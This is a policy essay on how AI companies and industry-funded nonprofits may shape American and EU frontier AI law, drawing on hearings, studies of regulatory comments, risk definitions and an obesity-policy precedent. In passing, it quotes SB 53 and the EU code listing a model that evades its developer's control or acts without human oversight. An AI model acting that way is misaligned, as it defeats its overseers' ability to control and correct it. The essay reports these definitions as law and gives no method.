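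Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was the only witness from an advocacy organisation. His written statement said that EFF had more than 30,000 dues-paying members and received less than 5% of its funding from corporate sponsors. He asked Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying personal data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. He also asked it to reform a foreign surveillance law that lets the FBI search Americans' messages without a warrant. He opposed limits on which models companies may release, a position closer to what many AI companies want than to the view of the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, who wanted companies to prove their systems were safe before release.

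Ramirez put all her questions to Guariglia. This fits Hall and Deardorff's account, in which legislators seek help from people who share their aims, although Ogles also asked Guariglia about surveillance and invited him to send suggestions. In her opening remarks, Ramirez had praised the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. No member asked Meserole about the requirement, so the Forum's director did not have to say during the hearing on frontier AI whether outside audits were a good idea.

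Cable and Guariglia made the plainest demands of the four witnesses, so their demands were the easiest to judge. A member who disliked one of the bills they named could ask about it or vote against it. Meserole's policy against advocacy may have made him more careful with evidence, and both he and Ogles described the Forum as industry-supported. But because he had said in his statement that he would not advocate, a busy reader could mistake his recommendation to "build on existing channels" for a technical finding.

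### Did the testimony change anything?

The testimony came after Trump had signed the executive order and two months after the investigation of Chinese models began, so it could not have shaped the order or prompted the investigation. The clearest immediate use of Meserole's evidence was in *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), a summary that the Republican majority of the House Committee on Homeland Security published the next day. It quoted two of his answers about distillation and ended the second quotation just before he turned to antitrust law. His evidence worked much like a subsidy, supporting a campaign the majority had already begun, but the summary left out the part that the Forum needed most.

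Ogles had taken more interest in antitrust at the hearing. He asked whether the law needed reform so that the country could be "more aggressive" in protecting itself. After Meserole said that clearer guidance would be useful, Ogles invited the witnesses to send him ideas, an opportunity the Forum had not formally requested. Replying with technical information would be consistent with a no-lobbying policy, but sending a draft antitrust exemption would be much harder to reconcile with it.

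If a later bill or antitrust notice resembled Meserole's advice, that would be weak evidence that he had influenced it. Ball had already raised the antitrust problem in 2025, and the Forum's members have their own lobbyists. Direct evidence might also be hard to find. Committee members' written questions and the answers to them normally go into the hearing record, but ideas sent to the chairman's office don't have to.

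### Six Senate hearings on AI

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined whether legislators tend to adopt what industry tells them, which a single hearing cannot show. Leach read about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, looking for shared ideas about what AI is and how to govern it. The Forum did not testify, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft did, and those companies are three of its four founding companies. Grouping the witness labels in Leach's appendix gives these totals.

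| Background | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 |
| Technology industry combined with academia or ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

The methods section and appendix both give the number of witnesses as 21, but in the results Leach writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants" and does not explain the difference. The industry was the largest group on either count, but its ten witnesses were 63% of 16 and only 48% of 21. If there were 21 witnesses, the paper's description of them as "overwhelmingly" representing the industry is too strong.

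Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer but could not yet do so. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat. The second idea was that nobody can stop AI. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies protect American values and that heavy regulation would help China.

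Leach's examples do not always support the claim that senators learned these ideas from industry. To illustrate inevitability, Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also contrasted Chinese and American values at the first hearing, while the executive whom Leach quotes on that theme spoke at the fifth. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies elsewhere, or both groups may have taken them from newspapers. Ogles likewise had his own reasons to worry about copied models before Meserole spoke.

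Leach also coded the transcripts alone, so we don't know whether another reader would have found the same themes. The coding started from theories about how powerful groups shape other people's view of their own interests, which makes a reader more likely to notice industry's ideas than anyone else's. The paper gives representative quotations but doesn't count how often senators accepted, questioned or rejected each idea. It is useful evidence that industry witnesses and senators talked about AI in similar ways, but much weaker evidence about who persuaded whom.

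Senators who repeated the industry's language did not always propose weak laws. Leach presents Blumenthal as unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI down, because he thought a pause would never happen. Yet in September 2023 he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed requiring developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Altman had suggested licensing at the first hearing, so an industry witness may have influenced that proposal too. If so, he encouraged a stricter rule than any that Congress or the states have since imposed on these companies.

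## Does funding change what a nonprofit tells the government?

Written comments are easier to study than testimony. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it must normally publish the text, accept comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. The comments stay on file, so researchers can check whether a nonprofit's comments change after a company gives it money.

The best quantitative evidence is *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), which matched gifts from the foundations of large American companies to comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. After a gift, a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were slightly more similar to the company's. It is much less clear whether the money caused this, because companies may give to nonprofits that are about to agree with them anyway.

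### Gifts and comments

A company's foundation must list each grant above $5,000 on its tax return and name the recipient. Bertrand and colleagues collected these lists for companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or the S&P 500. They used software to pick out nearly a million comments from organisations on regulations.gov, the government's rulemaking website. About 16,000 came from the companies and about 52,000 from nonprofits that had received at least one of the grants.

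The researchers compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time, to see whether the two were more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before. Comparing grantees with other nonprofits would not have revealed much. The foundation linked to the drug company Bayer, for example, might well favour health charities, and both Bayer and those charities have reasons to comment on health rules.

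A company and a nonprofit were 0.133 percentage points more likely to comment on the same rule in a given year if the company had recently given the nonprofit money. Bertrand and colleagues describe this as a 76% increase, because the average chance across all possible pairs and years was only 0.175%. That percentage exaggerates the effect on the nonprofits that companies actually fund, because most of the possible pairs never exchanged any money. The paper's simplest estimate implies that pairs with a recent gift commented on the same rule in roughly 1.3% of years, and 0.133 points is about a tenth of that. Most of the rest probably reflects what the company and the nonprofit had in common throughout the period.

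The common ground could include long-running funding, which this method can't assess because a nonprofit that receives a gift every year has no years without one to compare. The estimates therefore have little bearing on bodies that depend on regular dues from the same companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum.

Regulators still receive many comments from grantees. On rules the government classes as significant, usually because of their economic effects, agencies received about three comments from nonprofits with financial ties to the commenting companies for every five from the companies.

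Bertrand and colleagues scored how similar each pair of comments was by the words they shared, giving more weight to rare words. A recent gift made the two comments more similar by 6.1% of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. The effect is small, and the evidence for it is weak (it is significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%). They also measured how negative the comments were, and found no sign that grantees were using their donors' vocabulary to argue the opposite case.

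One of the paper's examples shows why these overlaps are hard to interpret. In 2010, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes affordable housing and credit for poorer families. A year later, both commented on a rule that would make lenders keep 5% of the risk on the mortgages they issued, unless the loans were especially safe. Both warned that the conditions for the exemption would shut out borrowers who could not afford large down payments. The paper does not accuse anyone of deception, and Greenlining had its own reason to object, since it wants more families to get mortgages.

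### Did the company buy the comment or choose the commenter?

Suppose a company and a think tank both comment on federal rules over eight years, and in four of those years the company has recently given the think tank money. The table shows what happened.

| | Years | Years with a rule that both care about | Years when both commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent gift | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| No recent gift | 4 | 1 | 1 |

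The think tank commented whenever a rule mattered to it and never otherwise, so the gifts didn't affect whether it commented. The company's staff saw the rules coming and gave money at those times. A researcher who can see only gifts and comments would still find that the company and the think tank commented together in 75% of the years with a recent gift and 25% of the others. A lasting friendship can't explain that difference, because the comparison is between different years for the same pair.

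Bertrand and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways. They allowed for years in which a particular company or nonprofit was unusually active, which cut the increase in joint commenting from 76% to 46%. Gifts made in the year after the comments were not linked to them, so companies do not seem to have been rewarding nonprofits for commenting. They also compared comments within the same agency, industry and type of nonprofit, and still found that they were slightly more similar after a gift.

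None of these checks fully removes the problem in the table, since a company that sees a rule coming would also give before the comments are due. Bertrand and colleagues reasonably reply that companies would have to target their gifts very precisely. But they also note that large companies employ people in Washington to monitor agencies every day, so such targeting is plausible.

Paying for honest comments can mislead officials too. Suppose five nonprofits think a proposed rule is too costly and five support it. Without outside money, only two from each side could spare the staff to write a comment. A company then gives money to the five critics, who all comment. The agency receives five comments against the rule and two in favour, and may conclude that independent opinion is mostly hostile, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. The officials could correct for this if they knew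 about the grants, but they would have to search through foundations' tax returns to find them.

In some cases, companies' funding has bought nonprofits' support. The Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 it filed comments with the state's utility regulator that repeated the company's lobbying material word for word. The regulator cited the comments when it cut its energy-saving goals by 90%. The conference's director later said that taking the money had meant supporting the utilities. In Missouri, an NAACP branch lost its regular grant from Peabody Coal after criticising coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

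The National Safety Council is a closer parallel to AI safety bodies. In a leaked budget document, staff at the oil company Mobil's foundation explained how most of their grants for 1994 would benefit Mobil. They recommended $35,000 for the council, which had a Mobil employee on its board. They also wrote that in 1989 the company had got the board to oppose any requirement to use alternative fuels until studies showed a reduced risk of death, illness or injury. This is Mobil's own account of its influence, and the board may have found the argument itself convincing. But the company clearly saw a seat on a safety body's board as a way to affect fuel policy.

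These cases became public because of leaks, lawsuits and journalists, so they don't show how common the practice is. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated how much corporate charity serves political ends. For each company and member of Congress, they counted the issues the company lobbied on that the member's committees handled. When that number rose by 1%, the company's political action committee gave the member about 0.64% more, and its foundation gave about 0.04% more to charities in the member's district.

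All contributions from political action committees (PACs) are political. If the political part of a company's charity responds to committee seats as strongly as PAC contributions do, that part must make up 6.3% of the company's total charity (0.040 ÷ 0.637). For 2014, that comes to about $1.13 billion of the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity, and about 2.5 times what their PACs gave to candidates. Other versions of the calculation give shares as high as 15.9%. The result also depends on the assumption that the two respond equally. If a seat affects PAC contributions twice as strongly as it affects political charity, the 6.3% becomes 12.6%.

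By these estimates, most corporate giving has no political purpose, which is a useful correction to the case studies. But the figure covers charity that might please members of Congress, so it doesn't measure the share of nonprofits' comments that companies have paid for.

### What agencies do with comments

A company gains little from a friendly comment if the agency ignores it, so Bertrand and colleagues also looked at final rules. They compared companies' comments with the discussion that agencies publish alongside each rule, in which officials explain their choices and reply to commenters. The binding text itself was too terse to compare, and an agency may change only a word of it. Among companies commenting on the same rule, the discussion was closer to the comments of those whose recent grantees had also commented, by about 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that habitually name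 commenters also cited these companies about a third more often. With other agencies included, the effect on citations was much smaller and sometimes not statistically significant.

Controlling for how much each company had spent on lobbying the agency barely changed the results. But the lobbying data don't record which rule a company lobbied on, so the pattern could still come from companies that lobbied hard on a rule and also recruited grantees to comment on it.

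An agency can discuss a comment at length and then reject it. According to Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they had rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect the rule in court, where a challenger might accuse them of ignoring an objection. The extra attention reported in *Hall of Mirrors* may therefore be partly defensive. Bertrand and colleagues say their measure shows, at a minimum, that a company has the regulator's attention.

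*When Will They Listen*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording, but much less often when the commenter wanted a different policy. Agencies replied in most detail to arguments about their legal authority but rarely changed policy because of them. A skilled technical commenter should therefore find it easier to get a definition adjusted than a requirement removed.

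An older study, Yackee and Yackee (2006), examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found more business influence. Businesses had an important influence on the content of final rules, other commenters did not, and business influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose. These findings and Love's can both be right, because an agency may adopt some of businesses' requests while citing and rejecting many more. But if agencies respond to the balance of comments, it matters whether officials treat an industry-funded nonprofit as part of the industry or as a separate voice.

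*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), another study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence. Congress pays a lot of attention to AI in general, but probably much less to a draft NIST document on testing methods.

### Comments on AI

The closest evidence on AI comes from Tran and colleagues, who in November 2026 published an analysis of the sources that commenters cite. They collected 40 federal notices about AI, from ten agencies, that had each led to an official response such as guidance or a report. After excluding comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments. They used language models to extract the citations, and the models missed between a tenth and a fifth of those in a hand-labelled sample.

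Businesses cited fewer sources than most other commenters. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. The table shows how often each group cited different sources, as a multiple of the business rate and adjusted for comment length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | 1.2* |
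| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Not significantly different from businesses.

Tran and colleagues use these results to test a theory called information capture, in which companies gain control over officials by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. If companies were doing this through public comments, their comments should contain the most evidence, but they contained some of the least. The researchers conclude that comments alone offer little support for the theory. They add that companies have much larger advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, so officials might still depend on industry for information that never appears in a comment.

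The conclusion is reasonable, but a count of citations does not measure how much an official learns from a comment. A developer can describe results from its own unreleased models without citing anything, and a regulator may value those results above ten published papers. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know how the citations affected regulators. Many of the 40 notices never led to a final rule that they could examine.

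More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study also cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of information capture through comments comes from a few organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, not from industry as a whole.

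The paper's discussion overstates its findings when it says that businesses most often refer to their own research. By the paper's own figures, universities did so in 40% of the works they cited, against 16% for businesses. Businesses did rely more on preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed. Preprints made up 64% of the in-house research that businesses cited and 39% of what universities cited, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

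The study also sorted commenters by type of organisation, not by funder. A think tank with several corporate donors would normally count as civil society, the group that Tran and colleagues praise as "honest brokers" because it cites a wide range of sources. Nobody has yet matched donations to comments on AI, as Bertrand and colleagues did for other rules. Until someone does, the table's gap between business and civil society can't show how much of civil society's evidence is independent of AI companies.

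### The Frontier Model Forum's comments

*Hall of Mirrors* covers charities that receive gifts from corporate foundations. The Frontier Model Forum would have been a poor fit for the paper even if it had existed at the time, because it is a business league whose members pay dues. It also has no unfunded period, so its opinions before and after funding can't be compared. The useful test is whether it tells the government anything that its members would not.

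The Frontier Model Forum discloses its industry support in its comments. It introduced itself to NIST as "an industry-supported non-profit" (Frontier Model Forum, 2024) and used the same description when it wrote to the White House the following March. Officials who read the first paragraph know to treat the advice as coming from the industry, which removes the main danger in the example of the ten nonprofits. They could still count the same opinion more than once if they received similar comments from the Forum and several of its members and took the agreement as confirmation.

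According to the Frontier Model Forum, its five public comments went to these bodies:

- NIST, on the misuse of powerful models (September 2024)
- the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, on chemical and biological models (December 2024)
- the White House, on its planned AI Action Plan (March 2025)
- NIST, on an outline for a testing standard (September 2025)
- the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the institute's successor, on the security of AI agents (March 2026)

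All five answered official requests, and none concerned a proposed binding regulation, so the research on final rules applies to them only loosely. An agency has more freedom with voluntary guidance because it does not have to justify every choice in writing to a court. That could make it easier for a commenter to influence the guidance, and harder for anyone else to detect that influence.

The Forum changed how it described itself between two of these comments. In September 2024 it told NIST it was dedicated to the "safe development and deployment" of frontier AI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), sent to the White House two months after President Trump took office, replaced "safe" with "secure" and put new stress on "national security and public safety risks". The Forum was probably adapting to its reader, as most organisations do when they write to a new administration. Two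 introductory paragraphs are not enough to show that its advice changed as well.

The comment on misuse is the best one to compare with a later text. NIST published a first draft of its guidance, AI 800-1, in July 2024, took comments until September and issued a second draft in January 2025. Other commenters believed they had influenced the second draft. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also welcomed several changes in line with its earlier feedback, including more detail on timing.

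The SIIA, a software trade association, had asked NIST to label some practices "aspirational" where there was no technical guidance on how to follow them. Because several groups asked NIST for changes, the published texts don't show whether the Forum was responsible for any particular one.

The Forum's ideas can also reach officials through other organisations' comments. The AI Alliance recommended that NIST build on several existing sources, including the best practices for safety evaluations that the Forum had published that July. An official could reasonably take this as a sign of wider agreement, but the agreement was less independent than it looked because Meta belongs to both groups.

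The White House comment is harder still to trace. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited suggestions for the AI Action Plan until 15 March 2025, and the Forum replied the day before the deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also sent their own proposals. A submission from the network AI 2030 (2025) opened by stating that the government could reuse its contents "without attribution". If the White House treated the other submissions the same way, officials could have copied a paragraph from the Forum or one of its members without crediting it in the plan. Comparing the submissions would show where the Forum and its members agreed, but finding out whose proposal the officials used would require the officials' drafts or emails.

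## Who decides which AI risks the law covers?

American frontier AI laws cover much the same dangers that the Frontier Model Forum works on. Some critics think this suits the companies, because the laws leave out harms from ordinary use of their products, such as biased hiring or a teenager's dependence on a chatbot. Others complain that companies and wealthy donors have played up unlikely disasters to get regulation they favor. Both criticisms are about which risks the laws cover, and legislators decide that mostly through the laws' definitions.

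A frontier AI law has to specify which models and harms it covers, how severe the harms must be, and how closely they must be connected to the model. It does not cover a harm that fails any of these tests, even if that harm is common.

### California's definition

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties concern "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

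- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* lists the casualty threshold and the three acts as separate alternatives, which makes the definition look much broader than it is.

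The definition covers the risk that a model gives someone expert help in making a nerve agent and the attack injures 60 people. It doesn't cover a model that steals $800 million from a bank on its own, because the loss is too small. It also excludes a chatbot that encourages 200 teenagers to harm themselves over a year. That total is four times the threshold, but these are 200 separate incidents and none involves a listed act. A recruitment model that wrongly rejects 100,000 older applicants isn't covered regardless of the number affected, because it causes no injuries or property damage.

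There are good reasons for a narrow definition. Lawsuits deal badly with very large harms, because even a rich company may be unable to compensate everyone. A law that covers fewer subjects is also easier to enforce. But a narrow definition limits what companies have to write about. The framework California requires from large developers deals mainly with catastrophic risk, so they can leave out discrimination and effects on children.

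The thresholds are also hard to change. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, set its damage threshold at $500 million, half the current figure. The California Department of Technology may recommend changes to definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can adopt them, so anyone who wants a broader law has to win another vote.

### The lists compared

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised frameworks "focused on severe risks" but did not say which risks those were (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). Each company would decide when a risk became intolerable, with input from governments "as appropriate".

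The European code has a list of risks, which changed as the experts redrafted it. *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, gives the original six. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code's chapter on systemic risk, gives the final text.

| Document | Risks it names | Test for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
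| Frontier Model Forum's mission statement | CBRN and advanced cyber threats | Significant risks to public safety and security |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | None | "Severe", with thresholds set by each company |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Help with CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
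| EU code, first draft, November 2024 | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | The AI Act's definition of systemic risk |
| EU code, third draft, March 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation. Discrimination, privacy and others became optional | The same, read as covering only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities |
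| EU code, final text, July 2025 | The same four, with a longer list of examples to consider | Specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant effect on the EU market that can spread at scale |

Every document that names any risks includes the Frontier Model Forum's two main subjects, cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. But California and the EU also cover loss of control, which the Forum's mission statement doesn't mention, and the EU covers manipulation too, so neither simply adopted the Forum's priorities.

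President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is a more likely source for California's list. It required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure SB 53 uses. Its definition of a dangerous general-purpose model listed CBRN weapons, powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control, in the same sequence as SB 53. The Forum was then three months old and just hiring its first employee. Its founders had more opportunity to influence the order than the Forum did, since the White House commitments they had signed in July already singled out biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks for testing. Those commitments also included testing for bias and discrimination, which the order dealt with separately.

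### Why discrimination left the European list

The third draft of the code made large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk, as Google and Microsoft had asked. Companies had to define risk tiers (levels of danger that trigger predetermined responses) only for the four risks that remained mandatory, according to the drafters' notes quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. The drafters explained that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

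*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, identifies gaps in each of those other laws. The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses apply to finished AI systems, and many systems built on a powerful model will not count as high-risk. The Digital Services Act requires only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on fundamental rights. Data protection authorities have to decide case by case whether their rules apply to a model.

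Suppose a small software firm builds a credit-scoring system on a large developer's model. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so the firm has to manage the risk of discrimination, but only where it can do so through its own system's design or the technical information it gives customers. If the bias comes from the developer's model, the firm can't retrain that model. The developer could, but under the third draft it might never have looked for the problem. Outside assessors might not catch the omission either, because the draft only required them to examine the risks the developer had selected.

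The two sides also disagree about which risks the Act treats as specific to the most advanced models. The drafters left out harms that simpler models also cause. The Center for Democracy & Technology replies that, according to the Act's own recitals (the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law), harmful bias is an example of systemic risk, and such risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also cites research in which larger language models became more prejudiced against speakers of African American English even as they understood the dialect better. This research is good evidence against the claim that discrimination has nothing to do with capability, though prejudice against speakers of one dialect is only a small part of discrimination.

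*Civil society’s urgent warning* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025), a letter to the responsible commissioner signed by many civil society groups, objected that protection against child sexual abuse material had also become voluntary. The final text moved slightly towards the signatories' position. Companies must still always assess the four specified risks, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But they must also look for others, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, economic security and child sexual abuse material. A company must therefore consider discrimination, but may then drop it after concluding that the risk is not specific enough to advanced models.

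The experts who chaired this part of the code had their own reasons for keeping it narrow. In a statement published with the final text, they said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, could soon cover hundreds of models, and they urged the Commission to focus on risks specific to the frontier. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, had warned about such risks for years and was not allied with the companies on regulation. Expert opinion and industry pressure favoured the same change, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

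Hugging Face objected to the four risks for a different reason. In its comments on the third draft, *EU AI Act*, it argued that the list would exclude smaller developers and researchers, who could not afford the required assessments. In its comments on the first draft, also titled *EU AI Act* (2024), it had warned that risks with better evidence might receive too few resources. Hugging Face had a commercial interest in a lighter code because its business depends on people sharing models freely, but its warning about resources is close to the rights groups' complaint.

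### What other laws cover

Leaving a harm out of a frontier AI law doesn't always leave it unregulated.

| Harm | SB 53 | EU code | Other laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring, credit or housing | Outside | An example to consider | Civil rights laws, an Illinois rule for employers that use AI, and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems |
| Emotional harm to children and other chatbot users | Outside | "Public mental health" is an example | Companion chatbot laws in California and New York |
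| Child sexual abuse images | Outside | An example to consider | Criminal law |
| Job losses | Outside | "Economic security" is an example | Little that is specific to AI |
| Loss of skills through reliance on AI | Outside | Not named | Very little |

California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Users can sue a company that harms them by breaking the law. New York has a similar law without a right to sue. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, even unintentionally.

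These laws mostly apply to whoever runs the chatbot or uses the hiring tool. That works well when the same company makes the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. An employer that buys software built on someone else's model is much less able to find out what is wrong with it.

### A precedent from Chinese obesity policy

The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) is an unusually well-documented example of an industry-funded nonprofit influencing which part of a problem officials worked on. Alex Malaspina, a vice-president of Coca-Cola, founded it in Washington in 1978, and food companies provide most of its money. In 1993 Chen Chunming, founding president of the Chinese government's Academy of Preventive Medicine, set up a branch in China. The branch became the country's leading sponsor of work on obesity, and in 2003 the health ministry issued guidelines the branch had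 created. By 2015 the branch had 38 corporate supporters, most of them food companies.

Susan Greenhalgh, an anthropologist at Harvard, investigated the branch for *Soda Industry Influence on Obesity Science and Policy in China* (2019). She interviewed 25 people, mainly obesity specialists, in Beijing in late 2013 and read the branch's newsletters from 1999 to 2015. She sorted the 72 obesity activities described in the newsletters by whether each emphasised diet or exercise. Her *Online Supplemental Content* (2019) gives the full counts.

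| Years | Activities | Diet | Exercise | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2003 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2004–2009 | 30 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| 2010–2015 | 30 | 7 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

Activities that emphasised exercise alone rose from none to 60% of the total. In the same period, Coca-Cola was promoting the idea that any food or drink can be part of a healthy diet if people stay active, which few obesity specialists accept. The branch held six international conferences on physical activity. Greenhalgh found that, leaving aside a Chinese economist, at least nine of the twelve foreign speakers worked for Coca-Cola or had ties to it or to ILSI. Coca-Cola's chief science officer told one of the conferences, "It's not our science, it's theirs." This could be true, since the company funded scientists who already favoured exercise. Companies may likewise give to charities that were already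 going to agree with them.

ILSI forbade its branches to advertise or endorse products, and the Chinese branch's leaders believed this kept their science free of commercial bias. Few of the people Greenhalgh interviewed seemed to consider that the companies largely set the agenda, or that unfunded work did not get done. At the time, China had neither a tax on sugary drinks nor limits on advertising food to children, the main dietary measures the World Health Organization recommends.

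ILSI replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (2019) that Chinese policy had always combined diet and exercise, and cited national documents that recommend both. It also said that at least three companies must fund every project, so that no one company dominates, and that no ILSI body lobbies or makes policy recommendations. But according to the same reply, the Chinese branch had helped provide "technical support and recommendations" for national obesity guidelines. The three-company rule offers little protection when most of the supporters sell food. Greenhalgh agrees that officials never dropped diet from policy, and the national documents show this, but they don't explain why China had no tax or advertising limits.

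Greenhalgh's numbers are weaker evidence than they first appear. If activities that emphasised both diet and exercise are included, the number involving exercise rose from 0 of 12 to 16 of 30 and then to 22 of 30. Only the first increase is statistically significant, and it coincided with a 2004 World Health Organization strategy that gave diet and exercise equal importance. The fall in activities on diet was not significant. The newsletters cover only the branch's own activities, and health ministry officials did not respond to her requests for interviews. She acknowledges that nobody can measure the effect on policy precisely. There is good evidence that the nonprofit's work moved towards its funders' message and that Chinese policy matched it, but somewhat weaker evidence that the nonprofit's work caused the policy.

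ILSI promoted exercise, a remedy that cost soda companies nothing, whereas the Forum concentrates on dangers from its own members' products, which are expensive to address. The two are more alike in leaving out harm from ordinary use. Health concerns about Coca-Cola involved people who drank its products as intended. Similarly, dependence on chatbots and loss of skills can come from customers using a model exactly as its developer hoped, while CBRN and cyber threats mostly involve criminals or hostile states misusing one.

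### Does safety work hold off regulation?

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use protective technology to influence law. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding existing rules and changing future ones. A company might avoid privacy law by encrypting or synthesising data so that the rules arguably no longer apply. To change future rules, it might steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards by promoting safety tests, techniques for aligning models with human values, or open release. A test can help a company politically and still be useful, and Yew and Judge don't claim that these methods fail to protect people.

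Yew and Judge's most persuasive example is safety testing. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support their own safety frameworks, but also describe the science behind them as too new for detailed law. In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic called this newness "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies and governments then pay for more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific. Yew and Judge count the Forum's AI Safety Fund as part of this research.

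The two claims about testing are consistent, because a new test can be worth running and still be a poor basis for a statute that will be hard to change. But companies already use these tests to decide whether to release a model, and a legislator can fairly ask why the tests are good enough for that decision but not for a legal duty. Yew and Judge rely mainly on the companies' public statements, so they show how the argument works but don't trace its effect on a particular provision.

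They also think safety work can draw attention away from the many low-paid workers who label data and check outputs, for example when developers advertise alignment methods in which one AI system supervises another. The CBRN and cyber lists don't cover those workers' conditions.

*Brainrot*, a 2026 paper by the University of Copenhagen researchers Chalkidis and Søgaard, examines the neglect of other harms. They searched the technical reports of seven leading model families from 2022 to 2025 for words connected with different risks. Developers had discussed discrimination and hate speech from the start and gave more attention to CBRN and cyber threats over the last two years, but said little about addiction or deskilling, the gradual loss of abilities that people stop practising. The pattern in research was similar. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, more than 2,000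 dealt with AI safety and only ten with threats to users' thinking or mental health. Two of those ten were about addiction and none were about deskilling.

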